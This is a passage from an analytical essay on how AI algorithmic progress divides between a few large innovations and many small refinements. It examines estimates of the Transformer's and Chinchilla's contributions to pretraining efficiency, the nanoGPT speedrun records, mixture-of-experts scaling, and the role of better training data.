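The split into two kinds of attempt is disputed. *One Process* (2020) rejects the popular view that innovations are either small tweaks or big ideas. If sizes follow a single heavy-tailed distribution, people may notice the many small changes and the few huge ones, overlook the middle, and conclude that there are two separate processes. Counting records also can't show whether there is one process or two.

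The model does better at predicting how access to the best solution affects progress. Refinement requires seeing that solution, so records should come faster when everyone can see it. In some of the programming contests, the organisers kept solutions secret for the first two days and then disclosed them. Open phases produced about 2.3 times as many records as closed ones over the same length of time. In closed data science competitions, current record holders could refine the best solution, and they kept setting new records at a nearly constant rate. Everyone else had to beat that solution without building on it, and their rate fell roughly as 1/n.

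### When follow-up ideas run out

Yin and Wang's model has an unlimited supply of components, so refinement gets harder for a while but never ends. Lu and colleagues present evidence that the supply runs down. They studied 7.18 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025 and treated each noun in a title or abstract as an idea. An idea is stable in a given year if at least ten papers use it that year and at least ten use it the next. It is new in the first year it is stable and dies after three consecutive years of not being stable, though it can come back later.

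The share of new ideas jumped after AlexNet in 2012 and after the Transformer in 2017, then declined each time. Lu and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the number of living ideas in each of three periods (before 2012, from 2012 to 2017, and after 2017). Ecologists use such curves for populations that grow quickly and then level off at the largest number their environment can support. Each breakthrough raised this ceiling, but the number of living ideas later fell below it, modestly after AlexNet and severely after the Transformer. With large language models, the number seems to have started falling before it reached the new ceiling, although Lu and colleagues caution that the period since 2022 is too short to be sure.

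Their explanation is that a stronger breakthrough attracts more of the field, which leaves less variety for the next breakthrough to build on. AI's share of computer science papers rose from 40% in 2017 to over 55% in 2025. Of 918,862 moves that researchers made between AI, systems and theory, 54% ended in AI. Attention also became less evenly spread across topics, as the Gini coefficient for keywords rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in eight years. Lu and colleagues note that for decades only a minority worked on neural networks, which most of the field had discarded.

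The same cycle appeared in structural biology after cryo-electron microscopy, which images frozen molecules, and after AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. AlphaFold brought only a small rise in new ideas but a large rise in living ideas, probably because it revived research on old problems that had been nearly abandoned.

Counting nouns is a crude way to measure innovation, however. A better optimizer setting could halve the compute a model needs without introducing a new term, while a fashionable new term might improve nothing. Some ideas may also disappear from abstracts because they have become too routine to mention. And the claim that stronger breakthroughs exhaust their follow-up ideas faster rests on only three breakthroughs, the last of which is still producing follow-up work. The paper is better evidence that a new approach opens up a limited stock of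 related work than it is for any particular rate at which that stock runs out.

### New approaches and refinements depend on each other

Refinements depend on an earlier approach, and many work only with that one. A new approach can also supply parts for later inventions. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* explains this with economist Martin Weitzman's argument that new ideas are combinations of old ones. With 100 ideas, there are 4,950 possible pairs. If one pair works, it becomes a 101st idea, which can be paired with each of the other 100. Most pairs will be useless, but each success adds more pairs to try.

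In the interview with AI Impacts, Hanson says that big insights, in turn, usually need many smaller matching ones before they work, which smooths out the overall pace of progress. He gives the example of locomotives, where the best machine of each period improved in steps, but the biggest jumps were a small fraction of the total improvement. A reader of Hanson's post on citations offered the first nuclear bomb as a counterexample. Many of the improvements that led to it had no effect on explosive yield by themselves, but together they took it from zero to about 20 kilotons. Many small advances can therefore look like one enormous advance when only the result is measured.

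This makes it hard to say how much of the progress a new approach is responsible for. Suppose a lab has refined its old approach until it is 4x as efficient as when it started. A new approach gives 3x over the same starting point, and five refinements that work only with the new approach would give 1.5x each, for a total of about 23x. In log gain, the new approach itself contributes 35% of that and its refinements contribute 65%. But the refinements are useless without the new approach, so the lab would still be at 4x without it. Switching is also only worthwhile because of the refinements, since 3x is less than 4x, and a lab that compared the two approaches before developing them would have kept the old one.

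## Language-model pretraining: two changes account for most of the measured gain

In language-model pretraining, unlike most of the fields above, researchers have measured individual innovations on a single scale, the compute needed to reach a given loss. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the measured gain to two changes, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers and a correction to how labs divided compute between larger models and more data. Much of the gain appears only at large compute budgets, where nobody has run the old method for comparison, so the result depends on a long extrapolation.

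### An estimate from published models

The total that later work tries to explain comes from Ho and colleagues, who mostly compared models that other people had already trained and tested. They collected the losses of about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard bodies of text, along with each model's size, training data and publication date. They then fitted the usual scaling formula with one addition, which makes every parameter and every token count for more as the years pass:

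L = A/(N·e^(gY))^α + B/(D·e^(hY))^β

Y is the number of years since a reference date, and g and h are the yearly rates at which parameters and data become more effective. Their preferred version drops the irreducible loss, which the data barely constrain. The fit implies that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

From this trend they estimated a cumulative gain of about 22,000x from 2014 to 2023, though Gundlach and colleagues quote that figure for 2012 to 2023, the full span of the data. The estimate is rough. A halving time of 8.4 months gives only about 7,400x over nine years, and the ends of the confidence interval give about 190x and 17 million x.

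The formula also assumes that models from the same year have the same efficiency gain, regardless of size. Ho and colleagues tried versions in which the exponents change over time, which would let gains depend on scale. These predicted unseen models about equally well, so the data could neither confirm nor rule out scale dependence. The researchers warned about this and pointed out that nothing in the data set directly shows a gain of even 10,000x.

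Their estimate for the Transformer, 7.2x with an interval of 3.3x to 45.7x, is about a fifth of the total log gain and has the same weakness. They assumed that switching to a Transformer lowers the loss by a fixed proportion and leaves the exponents unchanged, so the method was unlikely to detect a gain that rises steeply with compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a newer estimate based on benchmark scores, but it included too few models across a wide range of compute to analyse scale dependence.

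A more basic problem with inferring progress from published models is that labs don't choose their budgets at random. Whitfill (2025) shows in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this can bias the estimate in either direction. If the labs with the best methods also use the most data, the fit attributes some of the effect of their methods to the data and underestimates algorithmic progress. If good methods lead labs to use less data, the fit overestimates progress. In a simulation where data efficiency truly improved by 45% a year, the estimate was 16.5% in the first case and 93% in the second.

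Whitfill suspects that the estimate is too high. The exponent on data, β, is about 0.37 in controlled experiments but 0.04 in the fit to published models. The rate of progress is estimated by dividing by β, so a β nine times too small makes progress look nine times too fast. If the whole log gain were overstated by that factor, the 22,000x gain would shrink to about 3x. Whitfill calls this very much a first-pass argument, since the two values of β could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the range of model sizes in their data. But one of them, writing for Epoch AI, concedes that the objection is "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

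### Experiments on small models

Gundlach and colleagues avoided the selection problem by training their own models with old and new methods. They started from a Modern Transformer and reverted its components to older versions, some individually and some together. Their Retro Transformer uses older versions of four components: the activation function (the simple nonlinear step inside each layer), the representation of word order, the schedule for lowering the learning rate, and the normalization (which keeps the numbers inside the network in a manageable range).

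Most of these refinements were small, but a couple were much larger. Moving the normalization step from after each block of the network to before it gave a 1.87x gain, and using the AdamW optimizer instead of SGD, the classic method, gave 1.67x. Replacing an older type of normalization with a simpler one gave 1.09x. The choice among three learning-rate schedules made less than 5% difference.

These gains overlap, so the Modern Transformer was only 7.9x as efficient as an LSTM, not 21.7x. For example, a better optimizer might partly make up for badly placed normalization. The estimate also depends on the procedure, since fitted scaling curves give 7.9x and the individual training runs give 5.9x.

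Some innovations were too hard to test on small models, so Gundlach and colleagues took rough figures from the literature: at most 2x for mixture-of-experts models, about 3x for better datasets and 1.6x for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by the gains measured in experiments still gives less than 100x. If 22,000x is anywhere near right, most of the gain must come from elsewhere.

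They looked for it by training Transformers with between 1.6 and 29 million parameters and LSTMs with between 1.6 and 11 million. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was about 6,000 times larger than the largest of these. The Transformer was 7.9x as efficient as the LSTM at a loss of 5.3, which a Transformer reaches with about 10^15 FLOP, and 29x as efficient at a loss of 4.4.

The fitted exponents, which measure how fast the loss above the floor falls with compute, were 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the Retro Transformer and 0.093 for the Modern one. The two Transformer curves were almost parallel, as were the curves for AdamW and SGD. The later refinements moved the curve to the left, but the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer also made it steeper.

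### Why the gain grows with compute

The earlier formula for a scale-dependent gain used the old method's budget. For the LSTM and the Transformer it is easier to start from the new method's budget, C. Suppose the loss above the floor is p/C^a with the old method and q/C^b with the new one. The old method then needs a budget X for which p/X^a = q/C^b, so the gain is

X/C = (p/q)^(1/a) · C^(b/a − 1)

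If b is larger than a, the gain has no upper limit as long as both power laws hold. If b is smaller, the gain shrinks as the budget grows, and a method that helps at small budgets eventually becomes a disadvantage.

For the LSTM and the Retro Transformer, b/a − 1 is about 0.33, so the gain grows 2.1-fold with 10 times more compute and about 44-fold with 100,000 times more. The small-scale measurements fit the formula fairly well. Reducing the loss from 5.3 to 4.4 should take about 27 times more compute with the Modern Transformer and about 98 times more with the LSTM. The gain should therefore grow about 3.6-fold, which is close to the measured rise from 7.9x to 29x.

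A steeper curve can still bring only a modest gain. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) found several changes to the Transformer that improve its exponent. The best of them adds layers to the network partway through training. Its gain over a standard Transformer was 1.55x at 10^20 FLOP, and they project 2.7x at 10^25. The same 100,000-fold increase in compute less than doubles the gain here, because the exponents differ much less than those of the LSTM and the Transformer. Chen and colleagues also say innovations that improve the exponent are rarer than those that give a constant gain.

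### Correcting the split between model size and data

The second large change was to train smaller networks on more text for the same budget, which required no new architecture or optimizer. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that model size should grow much faster than the amount of data as budgets rise. That was the standard advice until 2022, when Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that it was wrong and that the two should grow about equally. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes, they demonstrated this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters that outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and had used the same compute but a quarter of the data.

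Kaplan's team worked with small models, left some parameters out of the count, and used the same warm-up period (the early part of training when the learning rate rises) for every run. These choices distorted the trend that the team extended to larger models.

To calculate how much compute Kaplan's mistaken rule wastes, Gundlach and colleagues assume that Chinchilla's scaling formula is true and compute the loss a lab would get by following the rule. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the rule gives about 50 billion parameters and 43 billion tokens, less than one token per parameter. The resulting loss is 0.53 above the floor, with 0.43 of that due to the shortage of data. The best split is about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens, for a total loss 0.43 above the floor. A lab that splits its compute optimally can match the loss from Kaplan's rule with about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP, a 3.7x gain in compute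 efficiency.

The same formula gives very different gains at other budgets:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain from correcting the split |
| --- | --- |
| 10^16 | 2.6x |
| 10^18 | 1.1x |
| 10^19 | 1.0x |
| 10^20 | 1.2x |
| 10^21 | 1.8x |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 3.7x |
| 10^23 | 7.3x |

The two rules agree at around 10^19 FLOP, so a test at that budget would have shown no difference. They diverge at smaller and larger budgets, and at very large ones the gain grows roughly as the square root of compute. The correction's benefit therefore depends on scale. The correction doesn't change the exponent of the best achievable curve, but it keeps labs from falling further behind that curve as their budgets grow.

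The figures for the largest budgets probably overstate how much labs wasted, because labs didn't follow Kaplan's rule that far. For a run with GPT-3's compute, the rule gives about 500 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, which is a waste of 11x by the Chinchilla formula. Ho and colleagues report that GPT-3 had about 1.7 training tokens per parameter, or roughly 300 billion for its 175 billion parameters, which reduces the waste to about 3x. For PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model from Google, the same calculation gives 3.6x, while following the rule would have wasted about 26x. Ho and colleagues used a different method and got similar numbers, from 1.75x at the scale of GPT-2 to 4x at the scale of PaLM. So 3.7x is a reasonable estimate of what labs gained from the correction in practice, but a larger figure for later years would be hard to defend.

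### The reconstruction

Combining these results gives Gundlach and colleagues a total gain of 3,360x between 2012 and 2023:

| Change | Gain | Share of log gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM to a Transformer trained by Kaplan's rule | 352x | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7x | 16% |
| Everything else they include | about 2.6x | 12% |

They evaluate the gains at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the compute level that the trend for notable AI models had reached in 2023. The last row is less certain than it looks because it combines a gain of about 1.3x for the measured refinements with a 2x gain that they assume for mixture-of-experts models.

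These shares are based on the Transformer's gain at 2023 budgets, but the Transformer was discovered in 2017. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to 2017 budgets and estimate a gain of about 77x. The compute used for notable models then grew about 4.2-fold a year, or roughly 5,500-fold by 2023. Under the fitted exponents, that growth multiplies the gain by 17, to about 1,300x. A lab that followed Kaplan's rule would have lost a factor of 3.7, leaving a gain of 352x.

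On these figures, the Transformer in its 2017 form accounts for 53% of the total log gain. The rise in its gain from 77x to 352x accounts for another 19%, and required larger training runs but no further discovery. The Chinchilla correction adds 16%, and the refinements and mixture-of-experts models together add 12%. Using the Transformer in larger training runs therefore contributed more than all the small improvements in the reconstruction combined.

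The totals have changed since the paper's first version, in November 2025. That version gave 6,930x for 2023, with scale-dependent innovations making up 89% of the log gain, and 21,400x for the compute frontier of 2025, with the two main changes making up 91%. The abstract for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML still gives 6,930x. The November 2026 revision halves the 2023 total because the estimated gain from the switch to the Transformer fell from 725x to 352x, while the other two factors stayed the same. The share of the two main changes hardly moved, since halving one large multiplier takes only 0.7 off a log gain of more than 8.

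The reconstruction still falls short of 22,000x by a factor of about 6.5. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenizers or a long tail of innovations they didn't test could fill the gap. But the 22,000x figure is so uncertain that there may be no gap, and the comparison is only weak evidence for or against the reconstruction.

### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP, and the headline result applies to compute budgets about 100,000 times larger. Epoch AI calls this "heroically extrapolating" and notes that the degree of scale dependence might itself change with scale.

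Because the gain depends on the ratio of two small exponents, slight errors in either exponent change it greatly. If the LSTM's exponent were 0.072 instead of 0.067, six orders of magnitude of compute would multiply the gain by 26 rather than 93. If it were 0.062, the multiplier would be about 410. Gundlach and colleagues' sensitivity analysis gives totals from 485x to 35,860x in its narrower version and from 17x to 2.16 million x in its wider one. The 17x total is lower than the 29x they measured directly, so it would require the Transformer's advantage to shrink at larger scales.

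The division of credit is much more robust than the total. If the true total were 485x and the entire reduction came from the Transformer's share, the Transformer would account for about 50x. Together with the Chinchilla correction, it would still make up about 85% of the log gain. The conclusion that two changes account for most of the gain would fail only if the true total were near the 17x end of the range.

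Gundlach and colleagues subtract the same irreducible loss, 1.9, from every curve. An error in that value would distort the two exponents in roughly the same proportion, so it would largely cancel out of their ratio. Comparing exponents from studies that treat irreducible loss differently is risky, because *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) shows that leaving it out makes fitted exponents far too small.

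The evidence on whether to trust curves from such small models is mixed. The same paper reproduces many known results about scaling, including the disagreement between Kaplan and Chinchilla, with Transformers only two layers deep. Chen and colleagues trained a model at eight times the largest budget they had used for fitting, and it landed on the predicted curve, but a factor of eight is far smaller than a factor of 100,000. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) finds that loss falls steeply at small scale and more gradually at large scale. The steep part differed somewhat between optimizers and the gradual part was almost identical, so a difference in slope among small models can disappear among larger ones. Nobody has run the corresponding test for LSTMs.

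I would expect the tuning of the LSTM to be the weakest point.

Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, and the exponent that Gundlach and colleagues found for theirs agrees with other studies that used similar data. They found very little literature on scaling LSTMs to check their LSTM exponent against. They put the same effort into tuning both architectures and switched off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, because it hurt the LSTM in this setting. But they kept the LSTM to one layer and made it larger only by widening it. One layer beat two at the smallest and largest sizes they tried, but that doesn't establish the best depth for an LSTM with billions of parameters. They acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap or even change how it scales.

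Other choices could have made the Transformer look worse than it is. The experiments used passages of only 128 tokens, and Chen and colleagues cite Kaplan's finding that Transformers scale better than LSTMs partly because they make better use of long contexts. That finding is also independent evidence for the direction of the result, though not for its size.

Other estimates of the Transformer's gain are mostly lower. Sanderson and colleagues estimate 20x to 50x at around 10^19 FLOP, where the fitted curves imply about 120x. Hernandez and Brown found 61x for translation between English and French. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a similar figure to Ho and colleagues, who were quoting Hernandez and Brown. Ho and colleagues' own estimate was 7.2x. The Transformer is the largest innovation in all of these comparisons, but its gain at 2023 budgets could easily be several times smaller or larger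 than 352x.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Several studies find that the gain from mixture-of-experts models is larger than 2x and grows with the compute budget, so the assumption of a flat 2x is probably wrong. These models use only a few of their sub-networks, or experts, for each token, so they can have far more parameters than an ordinary "dense" Transformer that needs the same compute.

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models and found that the gain of mixture-of-experts models over dense models rises as a power of compute. Their formula predicts a gain of over 7x at 10^22 FLOP for a design that uses about 3% of its experts at a time. To test the formula, they trained a mixture-of-experts model that uses 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters for each token, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters, on the same trillion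 tokens. The mixture-of-experts model reached a slightly lower loss with about a seventh of the compute. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), an earlier paper on the same family of models, also found that the advantage grew between 10^18 and 3 × 10^20 FLOP.

*Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues, 2024) estimates even larger gains, 20x at 10^20 FLOP and more than 40x beyond 10^25. It reports over 100 experiments that varied both the size of the experts and the amount of data. An influential 2022 study by Clark and colleagues had concluded that dense models would eventually overtake mixture-of-experts models at larger scales. Krajewski and colleagues trace this conclusion to Clark's team training every model on 130 billion tokens, which left the larger ones short of data. This is the same mistake that Chinchilla corrected for dense models. When each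 model had enough data for its size, the advantage of mixture-of-experts models widened as they grew.

How fast the gain grows is unsettled. Krajewski and colleagues' figures imply that it only doubles over five orders of magnitude, and *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) describes conditions under which adding experts mainly changes the scaling law's constants, not its exponents. Gundlach and colleagues defend the 2x figure as a cautious reading of comparisons that mostly found gains of about that size. They add that the better recipes for scaling the number of experts fall outside the years they study.

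Replacing the assumed 2x gain from mixture-of-experts models with Tian and colleagues' 7x raises the reconstructed total to about 12,000x. The Transformer's share of the log gain falls from 72% to 63%, mixture-of-experts models contribute 21%, and the Chinchilla correction drops to third place with 14%. With a 20x gain, the total is about 34,000x, above Ho and colleagues' estimate, and the Transformer's share is 56%. There might therefore be three large innovations rather than two. This wouldn't be evidence for many small improvements, though, because the measured refinements would then make up only about 3% of the log gain.

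### The choice of baseline

In Byrnes's hypothetical example, the choice of baseline determined whether the Transformer's growing advantage counted as algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues quantify this effect with a series of models that all use the same modern Transformer with mixture-of-experts layers and differ only in compute, which grows each year at the historical rate. The models' efficiency gain over an LSTM increases by 63% a year, but their gain over a dense Transformer stays at 2x.

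Extrapolating the LSTM-based trend means predicting that labs will keep moving further ahead of a method they abandoned years ago. That could remain true indefinitely even if training next year's model took no less compute than it would with this year's method.

The estimate of zero isn't quite right either, because it assumes that mixture-of-experts models give the same 2x gain at every scale. Krajewski and colleagues' figures suggest that the gain doubles between 10^20 and 10^25 FLOP. If so, progress relative to dense Transformers would be about 9% a year at the same growth in compute. Part of that progress would come from adjusting the design to the compute budget, since their models use finer experts as budgets rise.

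Another option is to hold compute fixed. Using the 2025 version of the figures, Forethought compares the 21,400x gain between 2017 and 2025 at growing budgets with a gain of only 155x at a constant 10^18 FLOP. At the fixed budget, the compute needed for a given loss halves about every 13 months instead of every 7. Nearly all of the 155x still comes from the one-time switch to the Transformer. The other innovations in the reconstruction give less than 3x over eight years at that budget, or one halving every five or six years. Including improvements in data and post-training, which the reconstruction leaves out, would make the pace faster.

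Economists have started to build this into their models. The standard approach treats capability as A · T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute, so better algorithms help equally at any budget. Cunningham and colleagues contrast it with an extreme alternative, min(A, T) · T, in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough compute to exploit them. If compute stopped growing, capability would rise to T² and then stagnate, however good the algorithms became. They think the standard form has been conclusively shown to be wrong. The experiments do contradict it among small models, where the Transformer's advantage more than tripled between two loss levels. How close the extreme form is to the truth depends on what happens at large budgets, where the evidence is still an extrapolation.

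## What counts as one innovation, and what pretraining measurements leave out

The Transformer's 72% share of the measured log gain depends on counting it as one innovation, although its designers built it largely from existing parts. Translation systems had used attention since 2014, added to networks that read text one token at a time. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, came from image recognition in 2015. Layer normalization followed in 2016. The 2017 Transformer removed the token-by-token reading and left attention as the only way for information to move between tokens.

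Suppose we count attention, residual connections and layer normalization as three innovations and divide the 352x gain equally among them on a log scale. Each gets about 7x, or 24% of the total log gain. The two largest innovations in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction then account for 48% of the total instead of 88%, even though the history is the same.

An equal split is arbitrary, but it's hard to find a better one because the parts interact. Log gains are the same in any order only if each innovation gives the same gain with or without the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attention alone would have given 2x, residual connections alone 2x, and both together 20x. Whichever part comes second gets credit for 10x. Averaging over the two orders gives each part about 4.5x, which is fair but doesn't correspond to any step researchers took. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress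 (v2)* offers a similar interpretation of Gundlach and colleagues' ablations, in which the parts of the old Transformer suited one another, as did the parts of the modern one.

To predict what many small experiments could find, it is more useful to ask how much a researcher had to get right at once. If each part improves results by itself, researchers can find the parts one at a time, so it makes sense to count them as separate innovations, and to count them as one only if they help only in combination. The Transformer is somewhere in between. Attention and residual connections had both proved useful in older networks, but dropping token-by-token reading works only if attention replaces it. Gundlach and colleagues compared whole architectures, so their experiments don't show how much of the 352x came from dropping token-by-token reading.

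### The nanoGPT speedrun

The nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, is the best-documented case of progress through many small steps. Entrants must reach a loss of 3.28 using eight Nvidia H100 chips and a fixed stream of web text, but they can change almost anything else. The starting point, from May 2024, was already a Transformer. It had 124 million parameters and took 45 minutes to train. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records by March 2026, including the starting point. By then the training time had fallen to 1.43 minutes, a 31x speedup.

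Trendshift's *Modded-NanoGPT* reproduces the public table for the first 23 records. Each record's log gain is ln(old time/new time), and the gains up to March 2026 total ln(45/1.43), or 3.45.

| Record | Change | Minutes | Gain | Log gain | Share of total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | Tuned learning rate, new representation of word order | 31.4 | 1.43x | 0.36 | 10% |
| 3 | Muon, a new optimizer | 24.9 | 1.26x | 0.23 | 7% |
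| 4 | Improvements to Muon | 22.3 | 1.12x | 0.11 | 3% |
| 5 | Four changes to the architecture and starting values | 15.2 | 1.47x | 0.38 | 11% |
| 6 | Muon's work spread across the chips | 13.1 | 1.16x | 0.15 | 4% |
| 7 | Newer version of PyTorch, the software library | 12.0 | 1.09x | 0.09 | 3% |
| 8 | Separate parameters for reading and predicting tokens | 10.8 | 1.11x | 0.11 | 3% |
| 9 | Extra skip connections and two other changes | 8.2 | 1.32x | 0.28 | 8% |
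| 10 | Lower-precision arithmetic | 7.8 | 1.05x | 0.05 | 1% |
| 11 | More skip connections, doubled learning rate | 7.2 | 1.08x | 0.08 | 2% |
| 12 | FlexAttention, a faster way to compute attention | 5.03 | 1.43x | 0.36 | 10% |
| 13–21 | Nine records | 2.93 | 1.71x | 0.54 | 16% |
| 22–77 | 56 records | 1.43 | 2.05x | 0.72 | 21% |

The log gains of records 13 to 21 were 0.08, 0.06, 0.11, 0.04, 0.06, 0.05, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.02. The largest gain accounts for 11% of the total, and the five largest (records 5, 2, 12, 9 and 3) account for 47%.

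The 76 log gains in the speedrun are more unequal than they would be under an exponential distribution, where the largest would average 6% of the total and the top five 24%. Most of the difference comes from combining an early period of larger gains with a later period of uniformly small ones. Among the first 20 gains alone, the largest contributes 14% and the top five 59%, compared with 18% and 58% under an exponential distribution. In a follow-up covering 82 records, METR (2026) found that training time fell by another 57% after about record 19, and that no single record contributed more than 8%.

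These shares also depend on what people chose to submit together. Record 5 contains four changes, record 9 three and record 2 two. Dividing each record's gain equally among its changes reduces the top five's share from 47% to 32%. But records 3, 4 and 6 all concern Muon, and counting them as one innovation gives Muon 14% of the total, more than any single record.

The speedrun's second track, for a model with 350 million parameters, is an extreme case. Its second record cut the time from 5.8 hours to 29.3 minutes by scaling up a bundle of methods from more than a dozen earlier records on the first track. That one entry accounts for 93% of the log gain over the second track's first eight records, so anyone who saw only this table would wrongly conclude that a single breakthrough produced nearly all the progress.

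### Better methods or better software

The chips stayed the same throughout the contest, so none of the speedup comes from better hardware, but some comes from software. Upgrading PyTorch gave a 1.09x speedup without any change to the model. Records 6 and 10 also changed how the chips do the calculations more than what they calculate. Together, these three changes account for a 1.33x speedup, or 8% of the log gain. Record 12 is harder to classify because METR describes it as essentially a migration to a newly released PyTorch feature, but it also let the model draw on much longer stretches of text.

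A few differences between entries are not progress. After record 21, the organisers changed the timing rules, and the recorded time for the same code rose from 2.93 to 3.00 minutes, then to 3.01 with a newer PyTorch. The listed times for records 22 and 23 are therefore slower than the original time for record 21. Correcting for this adds less than 1% to the total log gain.

In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach estimated how many operations each record used and found that nearly all the speedup came from using fewer operations. Everything else contributed about 1.1x. This is less than the 1.33x from the three software records, so if both figures are right, other changes must have made training use the chips less efficiently. Muon is a likely example, since record 6 sped up training by spreading the extra work Muon introduced across chips.

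Software plays a larger role in one contributor's own accounting. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes from the second half of 2025, with a rough estimate of the seconds each one saved. The ten method changes saved about 19 seconds and the six engineering changes about 9. No single change saved more than 4 seconds from a run of nearly 3 minutes. One of the engineering gains, about 1.5 seconds, came from slightly changing the number of a certain kind of parameter, which had been 64. The contributor has only a weak guess about why this helped.

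### Where the small steps came from

Many of the speedrun's steps were small because somebody else had already done the hard part. METR used an AI coding tool to help sort the records by where the idea came from. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries gave a 6.7x speedup, adaptations of existing work 3.0x, and inventions from the speedrun itself 1.6x. These are 55%, 32% and 14% of the total log gain. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. That invention was Muon, which developers later used in much larger models such as Kimi K2.

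METR's follow-up estimates that an imported change took about two hours of work for each 1% of speedup, and an invented one about eight times as long. An AI model made these estimates from the code and discussions, and they exclude the work behind the original papers. The early part of the speedrun is therefore better evidence about how fast people can adopt known ideas than about the sizes of new discoveries.

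The later part is better evidence about new discoveries, and its steps are tiny. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes a May 2026 record that cut the time from 81.8 to 81.2 seconds. Three students had tried a couple of dozen ideas, including new optimizers, and most had made things worse. The one that worked took about 15 lines of code. It subtracts from a layer's output some of the information the network already has about the current token, and the amount to subtract is learned during training. According to the post, contestants have tuned the existing parts for so long that a replacement rarely beats them, while an addition only has to improve the result.

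The contest fixes the data and the target loss, and a run takes between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP. An innovation that helps only at 10^22 FLOP could not set a record, and neither could the Transformer, because the baseline already uses it. The contest's results therefore don't show that progress in general consists of small steps.

Some of the speedrun's gains also shrink with scale. When the organisers applied the October 2024 version to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the model matched OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 on a standard test for $233 instead of $576. That is a 2.5x gain, compared with about 3.5x on the small model at the time. The two figures use different measures, so scale may not explain the whole difference. Gundlach suspects that some speedrun tricks work only at one model size.

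### How much of the progress is better data?

The speedrun and Gundlach and colleagues' experiments both leave out improvements in training data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge argues that better data explains most of what people call algorithmic progress. His example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but does vastly better on benchmarks. He attributes almost all of the difference to Qwen3's training data, which is more plentiful and much closer to the skills the benchmarks test. To test this, he proposed training models with an old and a new recipe, each on both old and new data, using the same compute. He said he would bet that the data matters more than the recipe.

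Patel and Han published an experiment much like this through the Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one public model recipe (the architecture, optimizer and training settings) and one public collection of text. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The collections start with OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. They end with UltraFineWeb, which draws on scrapes of the whole internet and uses a trained classifier to pick text that should improve a model. Patel and Han trained all 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP and drew scaling curves from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. Losses on different texts aren't comparable, so they compared the models by average score on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice.

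At 10^19 FLOP, better data gave a 12.0x gain and better recipes gave 3.7x. Patel and Han describe this as 3.24 times more gain from data, but that figure is the ratio of the two multipliers. In log terms, data contributed about twice as much as recipes (66% versus 34% of the combined gain).

They also found that the two kinds of improvement were mostly independent. A formula that adds one effect for the recipe and one for the data explains 88% of the variance in scores across the 49 combinations. The remaining 12% includes noise, since each combination had only one run.

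The compute gains don't combine as neatly. Multiplying 12.0x by 3.7x gives 44x, but the newest recipe on the newest data was only about 15x as efficient as the oldest pair (1.57x a year for six years). This may be partly because the newest pair needs so little compute to reach the old pair's score that the improvements help less at that scale. About 30% of the combined log gain is lost when both improvements are used together, so the overlap is larger than the 88% figure suggests.

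Patel and Han think data might matter less for larger models. A small model benefits from carefully selected text because it has little capacity. A large one may do better with more text of lower average quality, because strict filtering leaves so little that the model has to train on it dozens of times. Many improvements to model design also help only with large models or long passages, and the experiment was too small to detect them. The balance between data and model design could therefore be very different at the scale of leading models.

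The choice of test matters too. The Pile, a 2020 collection that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, scored much worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han say this isn't surprising, because most of the tests are multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. On tests of programming or law, the Pile might have looked like an improvement.

### Is better data one innovation or thousands?

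If the whole 12x counts as one innovation, it is larger than anything in the pretraining reconstruction except the Transformer. If it came from a thousand equally good decisions about which pages to keep, each one contributed a gain of 1.0025x, far too small for any experiment on this scale to detect. Both descriptions are partly right, because training a classifier to choose text is one general idea, but using it also requires many small decisions about sources, thresholds and proportions.

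The many-innovations description fits recent data work better. Millidge points out that AI companies pay experts such as doctors and PhDs to write questions and worked answers, and that two data-labelling companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, each have revenue of about $1 billion. Companies also build practice environments for their models, including close copies of particular websites. A set of chemistry problems mostly helps with chemistry, so its gain depends on how much of the test is chemistry. Replying to Millidge, a co-author of Gundlach and colleagues' paper made a similar point. He thinks many specific changes led to many specific differences in ability, which are hard to add up in the same units.

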